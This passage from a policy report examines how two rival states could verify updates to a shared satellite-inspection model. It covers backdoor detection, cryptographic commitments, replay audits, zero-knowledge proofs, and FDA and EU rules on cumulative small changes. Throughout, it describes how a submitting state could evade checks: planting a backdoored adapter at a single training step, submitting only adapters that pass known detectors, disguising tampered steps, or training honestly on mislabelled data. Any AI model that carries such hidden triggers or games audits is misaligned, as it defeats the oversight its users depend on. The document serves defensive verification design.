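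No inspection described here can rule out a hidden trigger. When Goel and colleagues trained a describer to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right in any of the five models. They compare the problem to a short program that returns "yes" only if a scrambled version of the input matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it can return "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so may be practically impossible.

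State B could still reject an update on evidence that it can make launchers disappear from the results, even if nobody ever found the arrangement of vehicles that triggers this.

The more often a method finds real backdoors, the more a clean result should reassure State B. Suppose State B thinks there is a 10% chance that an adapter contains a backdoor. At Bulut's rates for adapters, a clean result from the output comparison would lower that to about 1.6%. A clean result from the weight summary would leave it at 10%, because that method never found a backdoor in an adapter. Both figures apply only if the attacker did not prepare for the test. State A could run the published methods on its own updates and submit only one that passes, so State B also has reason to ask for proof of how State A trained the update.

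## Checking that the declared training is what was run

State A can say that it trained its update on 300 images of the new facility, with certain settings, and changed nothing afterwards. Replay and cryptographic proofs can check whether that training produced the submitted weights, but not whether the resulting model is acceptable. They could still expose a secretly added set of training images, or a backdoor that State A edited into the weights after training, without anyone having to find the backdoor's trigger.

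### Fixing the record in advance

These methods use commitments, which fix a record before anyone else sees it. State A combines the record with a long random number, called a salt, and sends State B a hash of the two. When State A later discloses the record and the salt, State B recomputes the hash, which would differ if either had been altered. Without the salt, State B could guess the record early by hashing plausible records until one matched.

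State A can build a Merkle tree by hashing each labelled image in a set, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. To prove that an image belongs to a set of 300, State A needs to disclose only that image and about nine hashes. State B could therefore ask to see a random sample while the other images stay secret. If a quarter of the 300 labels were wrong, a sample of 10 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only three were wrong, a sample of 30 would include at least one about 27% of the time.

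Commitments could also stop State A from training twenty adapters and submitting the worst. State A would first commit to its data and settings. Each state would then commit to a random number, and only after both had committed would they reveal the numbers and add them to get the random seed. State A would be allowed only one run per proposal and could not choose its seed. It could still experiment with different sets of images before committing.

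### Replaying a sample of steps

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, describe a system for checking LoRA training by an untrusted provider. It has five stages:

1. The parties agree on the recipe and commit to the original weights, the data and the settings.
2. During training, the provider commits to a record of every step, which includes hashes of the examples used and of the training state before and after. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, which fixes their order. The provider regularly saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the training state.
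3. The provider seals the whole record with a final hash.
4. A random draw chooses the steps to check.
5. The checker loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, reruns the training up to each chosen step and compares the results with the record.

The steps to check must be drawn after the seal. Otherwise, the provider would know which steps nobody would check and could cheat only in those. Along with the adapter's weights, each checkpoint must include the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data, since all of these affect the next step.

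In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers planted three faults in a 100-step run: a false error figure at step 19, a misreported update size at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. Ten steps were drawn for checking. The first seven passed, and the checker then rejected step 35, where the record gave an update size of zero and the rerun gave 0.085. Training took 363 seconds, and checking up to the rejection took 145 seconds.

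Replay is hard because, to save time, graphics processors often vary the order in which they add numbers, and that order affects the last digits of the result. Xia and colleagues used settings that keep the order constant, and reproduced bit for bit all 2,100 steps they tested on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. These settings and the record-keeping together made training the 7-billion-weight model 13.4–49.9% slower, with the greatest slowdown on the longest texts. The checker also needed the same type of processor and the same software as the provider.

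### The odds of catching a false step

If k of N steps are invalid and the checker draws s of them at random, the chance of drawing at least one invalid step is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a run of 200 steps, this gives:

| Invalid steps | Chance that 10 checks catch one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 180 |
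| 5 | 22.83% | 74 |
| 10 | 40.85% | 41 |

The first row matters most to State B, because a single invalid step can be enough to insert a harmful adapter. State A could train the adapter in secret, swap it in at one step, and continue honestly, so that every later step follows correctly from the one before. Replaying from a checkpoint also covers some neighbouring steps, which improves State B's odds of catching the swap, but not by much if State A chooses the step carefully. State B could also measure the distance between successive checkpoints, since a swap would usually show up as a large jump. If State A spread the swap over many steps, each jump would be smaller, but a random draw would be more likely to include an invalid step.

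Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching an invalid step by checking steps with unusual errors or update sizes more often. In a 100-step run of a 1.5-billion-weight model, they compared how long this method and purely random checks took to reach at least a 90% chance of drawing an invalid step. The method took 49% and 67% less time in two cases where the provider had secretly quadrupled the learning rate at some steps. It took 38% longer when the provider had skipped updates, which did not look unusual. The researchers chose the number of checks using their knowledge of the faults, which State B would not have. State A also writes the reports used to identify unusual steps, so it could make the invalid ones look ordinary.

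For an adapter, State B would do better to rerun all of the training than to check random steps. In the same experiment, 37 random checks took 265 seconds. An audit of every step took 766 seconds, but it checked each step separately and so replayed 395 steps to cover 100. At that rate, a single rerun from start to finish would take about 194 seconds, less than the random checks, and it would catch any invalid step. It would also give State B its own copy of the final weights. The hash of that copy should match the hashes of the file State A submitted and the model in service.

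### Checking without seeing the weights or the data

State B needs the images to rerun the training, but State A may refuse to share them because they show how sharp its sensors are. In other systems, part of the training is secret.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a way to check training when a customer supplies the data and a company wants to hide its weights. The company trains on ordinary processors and commits to records as it goes. Later, a trusted execution environment on the company's premises recomputes the parts the customer selects and reports only whether they match the records. The protected memory in the tests was only 16 gigabytes, so AFTUNE divides the work into blocks, typically four layers over eight steps. It works with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues tested it on language models with up to 14 billion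 weights and on two image models, which are closer to the inspection case.

AFTUNE accepts small differences because the protected processor rounds differently from the one used for training. Xia and colleagues object that a cheat could make many changes, each too small to notice, that add up. Jin and colleagues found that planting a backdoor in the weights took changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. This is reassuring about a single alteration, but it does not show whether small changes could accumulate undetected.

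The choice of blocks to check matters as much as their number. In calculations for an 8-billion-weight model, if a company had replaced a tenth of the training examples, checking a random 20% of all blocks would detect the change 35.9% of the time. Checking 10% of the blocks that receive the examples would detect it 97.8% of the time.

The two states would need to keep State A's images secret rather than the model, since both already have the approved baseline. A trusted execution environment could probably hide the images too, but AFTUNE relies on the customer knowing the data and checking it against the record. The states would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

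A zero-knowledge proof lets State A prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. Much of the method relies on turning matrices into polynomials. Two different polynomials are equal at very few points, so if both sides of an equation match at a random point, they are almost certainly the same. The checker can therefore confirm a large matrix multiplication without repeating it.

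VeriLoRA, which Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) first presented under the title *zkLoRA*, produces such proofs for every step of LoRA training without revealing the weights, the adapter or the data. For a step with one training example, making the proof took from 122 seconds on a 3-billion-weight model to 249 seconds on a 13-billion-weight one. Committing to the intermediate values took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. If each of State A's images took as long as the slowest case, one pass through 300 of them would take 67 hours.

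*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also proves that each example came from a committed dataset and that the training respected quotas, such as a 5% limit on medical data. Two states might similarly limit the share of images from any one satellite. The system combines the proofs of all the steps into a single proof of 4–6 megabytes, which a laptop can check in under 200 milliseconds. The proofs cover training with simplified arithmetic, which made the model 2–3% worse on a standard measure of text prediction. State A would have to submit the model trained this way, because an ordinary run would produce different weights.

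| | ReplayAudit | AFTUNE | VeriLoRA | Verifiable Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Sampled steps, exactly | Sampled blocks, within a tolerance | Every LoRA step | Every LoRA step, data source and quotas |
| What the checker must trust | Its own matching hardware and software | A protected processor | Cryptography | Cryptography |
| What stays secret | Nothing needed for the replay | Weights | Weights and data | Data and intermediate values |
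| Largest model tested | 14 billion weights (replay only) | 14 billion | 13 billion | Not named |
| Extra cost | Training 13–50% slower at 7 billion weights | Training 11–28% slower at 14 billion | About 5–13 minutes per one-example step | 17–31 seconds per step |

### What adapters save

AFTUNE provides the most direct comparison between adapters and full fine-tuning, because Jin and colleagues ran it with both. These are the results for 2,048 examples on Qwen3-14B:

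| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Training time without records | 114.9 s | 79.7 s |
| Extra time for records | 17% | 13% |
| Stored records | 206 GB | 151 GB |
| Protected check of one block | 77.5 s | 41.1 s |

An adapter's checkpoints are tiny, and it has far fewer weights to hash. But every example still passes through the whole model, so AFTUNE has to store the same activations and the same gradients (the error signals that training sends back through the layers). These make up nearly all of the 151 gigabytes. Saving the adapter's checkpoints eight times as often added only about one gigabyte.

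ReplayAudit does not store activations, because the checker has the whole model and can recompute them. This makes the storage advantage of adapters much larger. With adapters, a checkpoint for its 7-billion-weight model took 61 megabytes. With full fine-tuning, a checkpoint would take about 46 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, because it would hold all the weights and the two running averages that the optimizer keeps for each.

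Both zero-knowledge systems are designed for adapters. Akgül and colleagues say that full fine-tuning still takes a lot of computation to prove, so State A could currently use such a proof to keep its images hidden only if it proposed a small update.

### Checking a full training run

Full retraining consists of the same kind of steps as a small update, so replay can work for it too. But ordinary training does not give exactly the same result each time, even with the same seed, and two rival states may not own the same processors or trust each other's.

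*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports a method that produces identical training results on three types of Nvidia processor. The method calculates with more digits than it needs and then rounds. Two processors can still round differently when a value is close to the boundary, so the trainer records which way it rounded and the auditor uses that record to round the same way. The method reproduced both full training and fine-tuning of GPT-2 (117 million weights) and ResNet-50 (23 million). With a fixed seed, it would remove the disagreement that D'Amour and colleagues measured between retrained copies of ResNet-50.

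The largest example is Open-1B, a language model with about 1 billion weights. According to *OPEN-1B* (2026), every operation from the random starting weights to the finished model is reproducible, on ordinary processors as well as Nvidia and Apple graphics chips. The developers released the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can rerun any part of the training. Reproducibility made the main matrix calculations several times slower than usual. The reproducible operations come from a proprietary library called RepOps, so rival states would need to inspect its code or write their own library.

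*Verde* (2025) uses the same library to settle disputes. Several trainers do the same run, and a referee intervenes if their results differ. The referee could find the first disputed step among a million in about 20 comparisons, by comparing hashes from halfway through the run and then repeatedly halving the range. The referee then has to redo only the disputed calculation. At least one trainer has to be honest, and *Verde* warns that trainers might collude or share a faulty data centre. Two rival states are unlikely to collude, and each can rely on its own run. If the disputed calculation is small enough, each state could also check the referee's answer on a processor it trusts.

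### What a rerun would cost each party

The costs depend heavily on the kind of model. These estimates are for one run on a single graphics processor:

| Run | Assumed training | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| Update to an image classifier | 300 images, 10 passes | 10 seconds |
| Whole image classifier | 1.28 million images, 300 passes | 355 hours |
| Adapter for a language model | 300 steps of 32 examples | 17 minutes |
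| Whole language model | 15 trillion tokens | 475,000 hours |

The image figures use Jin and colleagues' training speed for ViT-Large, a model with about 300 million weights, with every weight trainable. The adapter figure uses Xia and colleagues' 3.47 seconds per step on a 7-billion-weight model, which already includes exact arithmetic. The last row assumes 7.6 billion weights, six operations per weight for each token, and a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second.

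Each state could therefore rerun a small update with very little computation. Retraining the whole language model would take 20 days on 1,000 processors, or about two months if exact arithmetic made training three times slower. Retraining a specialised satellite classifier would take 32 processors about a day and a half, even at a third of the normal speed. If the shared model is of that kind, saving computation is not a strong reason to prefer small updates.

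Access to the data is a bigger obstacle. State B needs 300 images to rerun State A's correction, but rerunning the full training requires the entire collection, including everything State A contributed. The states could keep the data and do the rerun in a jointly guarded data centre, but each would have to be sure that nothing leaked out.

### Honest training on harmful data

Xia and colleagues' simulations included harmful examples that were already part of the agreed dataset. The checks caught none of them, at any level of sampling, because every training step was correct. A complete rerun, a protected processor or a zero-knowledge proof would miss them for the same reason. If State A labels 30 launchers as lorries, commits to those labels and trains exactly as it promised, State B will find that everything matches.

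State B can look for wrong labels if it is allowed to see the images. It could still miss misalignment passed on from another model through harmless-looking data, because a commitment does not reveal how State A produced its data. The parties could extend the record back to the satellite, for example by having each camera sign its images, but the labels would still depend on State A's judgement.

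Secrecy makes this worse, because a proof that hides every image to protect State A's sensors also prevents State B from noticing the mislabelled launchers. Before relying on such a proof, the states would have to agree on how many images State B's experts may examine and who chooses them.

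## How regulators treat a series of small changes

Even if two states can verify how an update was trained, they still need a rule for when an update requires a complete new review. Medical regulators have long needed such a rule too, because manufacturers keep changing their products after approval. Their rules are designed for mistakes and commercial pressure rather than sabotage, but some directly address small changes that add up.

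### Software changes in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many devices through a route called the 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an older device already legally on sale. The manufacturer needs a new clearance for any later change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or that makes a major difference to its intended use.

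The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply this test to a series of changes. The manufacturer should compare each new version with the most recently cleared one, however many unreviewed versions came in between. When the cumulative effect crosses the threshold, the manufacturer should apply for a new clearance. This baseline comparison would have stopped the earlier series of 20 small updates well before the end.

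The manufacturer makes the first decision about whether a change needs a new clearance. It assesses the risks and then runs its usual tests. If a result is unexpected, it reconsiders any decision that the change was minor, but good results do not excuse a change that the risk assessment found could be significant. The rule covers significant improvements as well as losses, so a correction like State A's could need a new clearance even if everyone expected it to help. The FDA also warns that traditional statistics cannot give the probability of a software failure. If a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of harm, it should judge the risk by severity alone. By that standard, State B could treat a possible loss of launcher detection as serious without showing that it was likely.

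A change usually needs no new clearance if it is made only to strengthen cybersecurity or if it only returns the device to its cleared specification. The exemption for restoring a specification would suit two states that want to go back to their approved baseline. The cybersecurity exemption would be riskier for them, because State A could describe a harmful update as a security fix.

Manufacturers must document the changes they consider minor, and FDA investigators can ask for the records. The next application should also describe any changes since the last clearance that affect what the original application covered. But each newly cleared version becomes the point of comparison for later changes. Its clearance is based on a comparison with a predicate, which may have reached the market through a comparison with an even older device.

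### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) examines one such history, that of the ASR XL, a metal hip socket made by DePuy. The FDA cleared the socket in July 2008 without a clinical study. Ardaugh and colleagues used FDA records to trace its ancestry back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 different socket components. A device can have several predicates, so these devices form a branching family tree rather than a single line of 95 steps.

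In 2010 the National Joint Registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of DePuy's ASR XL hip implants needed further surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

A finding of substantial equivalence means that the FDA considers a device at least as safe and effective as its predicate. If that had been strictly true at every step, the ASR XL would have been at least as safe as its earliest ancestors. But according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), those ancestors were three hips from before 1976 that had all gone out of use because they needed further surgery much more often than others. The ASR XL also combined three features that had each appeared in earlier devices but never together. State B would face the same problem if it approved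 two adapters separately and then had to accept them in combination.

Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, explained that the law required the agency to accept an eligible predicate unless the FDA or a court had ordered it off the market. A voluntary withdrawal therefore did not disqualify a device. Shuren wanted Congress to change this rule.

However, the hip case is weaker evidence against using the 510(k) route for low-risk devices. Congress had intended high-risk devices like this hip to go through premarket approval, which requires clinical data, and had let them use the 510(k) route only as a temporary measure. Ardaugh and colleagues also chose an implant that had already failed, so their study shows how a chain of approvals can go wrong but not how often. Premarket approval has limits too. In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching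 Patients* (2013), Redberg said that it does not always involve randomised trials.

The two states would start from a better position because both have tested their baseline. But they would repeat the mistake if they accepted an update because its description resembled an approved update's, without measuring what it does.

### Approving changes before anyone makes them

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. This approach suits an implant better than an AI model that its developer wants to keep retraining. Congress therefore added a provision for predetermined change control plans in December 2022. The FDA reviews such a plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again for each one.

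The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) recommends that a manufacturer's plan list the specific changes it intends to make and how it will make and test each one, including the pass marks. The plan should also assess the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

The tests should compare every new version with both the last modified version and the original device, before any planned changes. If a version fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version. The manufacturer may test again only if an investigation finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Two rival states would need to restrict retesting, since State A could blame each failure on something else and repeat the test until a version passed by chance.

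A plan can cover retraining on new data of the same type or accepting images from a new model of scanner, but it cannot change what the device is for. The new scanner is similar to a new radar satellite that the states might want to add. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and changing the plan itself generally requires another review. If the manufacturer doesn't follow the plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

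The rules also guard against chains like that of the hip implant. If another manufacturer uses the device as a predicate, it must compare its product with the version the FDA authorised, before any planned changes were made. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application.

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. The researchers who counted them could not identify what was discouraging manufacturers. One possible reason is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and developers of innovative AI often can't anticipate theirs. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on European plans to adopt the same mechanism, describes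 this limitation. Similarly, two states could anticipate that new types of building would appear, but not what they would look like.

### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve, one of the devices with a plan, is a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis from CT scans. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested its second version against the one the FDA had authorised. Some of them work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

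The update added a second neural network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Both versions diagnosed the same 300 patients, none of whom were in the training data.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified (of 83) | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Patients without it correctly identified (of 217) | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The two versions disagreed on 10 patients, and the percentages imply that eight of those changes were corrections and two were new errors. The update was large by the number of weights added, but it changed few verdicts.

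For version 2 to pass, testing had to show that it was less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on each of the two measures. If each version were compared only with the one before it, two updates could together lose almost 20 points. State B would probably not accept even a single loss of nearly 10 points if it affected launchers.

The FDA leaves such margins to each plan. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) point out that neither the US nor the EU rules set numerical thresholds for accepting an update or withdrawing one. They built a system that applies fixed limits automatically and tried it on a model that predicts sepsis. The first version detected 72.3% of cases, and the system allowed later versions to fall up to 1.5 points below that. One version detected 70.2%, so the system referred it for clinical review. The system rejects a version outright only if it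 detects less than 65%.

However, the system approved the next version, which detected only 69.7%. This seems inconsistent with the 1.5-point limit, and it suggests that two states should test the software that enforces their limits as carefully as they negotiate the limits.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements, before it goes on the market. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

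Changes planned in the first assessment are therefore exempt, much as they are under an FDA plan. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how much detail the provider must give about them. Experts disagree about how similar the two systems are. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* treats change control plans as already allowed by the AI Act, whereas Afdideh and colleagues find no equivalent yet in any EU instrument.

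The definition refers to "a change" and gives no method for adding up several. Every version must still meet the same requirements, so a series of changes could not legally take a system below them, but it could use up any margin above them. If a rule required a model to find 85% of launchers and the baseline found 95%, ten updates that each lost one percentage point would all comply.

The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the new dates for the two groups of high-risk systems. The rule on substantial modification therefore has no track record yet. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes,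 so it would probably not cover the inspection model even if one of the states were in the EU.

### One third of the original training compute

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model, such as a large language model, counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The company then takes on a provider's legal duties for the modification.

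Hardly any small update would use close to a third of the compute used to train the original model. By the estimates in the previous section, it would take more than 500,000 adapters to reach a third of the processor time used to train a language model with 7.6 billion weights, though processor time is only a rough guide to compute.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. An update of 13 numbers can noticeably alter a model's answers, and training on a few thousand bad examples can make a model broadly harmful. Both use a tiny fraction of the threshold compute. Editing the weights directly takes hardly any training. Conversely, a long run at a very low learning rate could use a great deal of compute and change almost nothing.

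A compute limit is practical because a company can estimate compute before it starts, and nobody has to agree on which behaviours to test. The Commission also uses the limit to decide who is legally responsible for a model, and a company that can afford a third of the original training compute can probably afford to meet a provider's legal duties. Two states could reasonably use a compute limit to require a full review of very large changes, but staying below it would not show that an update was harmless.

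### Who decides that a change is small

| Rule | What a change is measured against | Who decides first | What triggers full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, software changes | Most recently cleared version | Manufacturer | Possible significant effect on safety or effectiveness, or a major change of use |
| FDA, change control plan | Original and last modified versions | Manufacturer, using tests the FDA has approved | A significant change outside the plan |
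| EU AI Act | First assessment, including planned changes | Provider | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose |
| Commission's compute threshold | Compute used to train the original | Company modifying the model | No review, but new legal duties above one third |

Under all four rules, the company that wants the change makes the first judgement. This works because an authority can demand records, overrule the company and punish it. State B has no such power over State A. If it disagrees, it can only refuse the update or leave the agreement. It could not safely let State A decide which changes are too small to report, because it has to worry about a long series of small changes. Both states would have to accept every update before it entered service, even one that an FDA-regulated manufacturer could release and simply record.

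Change control plans would be the easiest of these rules to adapt. The states could agree on the tests and limits before either knew which update would come first or which side it would favour. For example, they might allow either state to add a newly declared type of building, as long as launcher verdicts stayed within a fixed distance of the approved baseline. State B would run those tests itself, on its own secret images, whereas the FDA relies on the manufacturer's tests.

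Agreeing on the limits could still be difficult. When the FDA and a manufacturer cannot agree on the details of a plan, the manufacturer can withdraw the plan and the FDA can authorise the device without it. The states could likewise adopt the model without a plan and negotiate each update separately.

The two rival states would also have to decide when an updated model becomes the new baseline. The FDA makes that decision each time it clears a new version. If the baseline moved automatically with every accepted update, there would be no limit on total drift, so the baseline should move only after both states have examined the whole model again.
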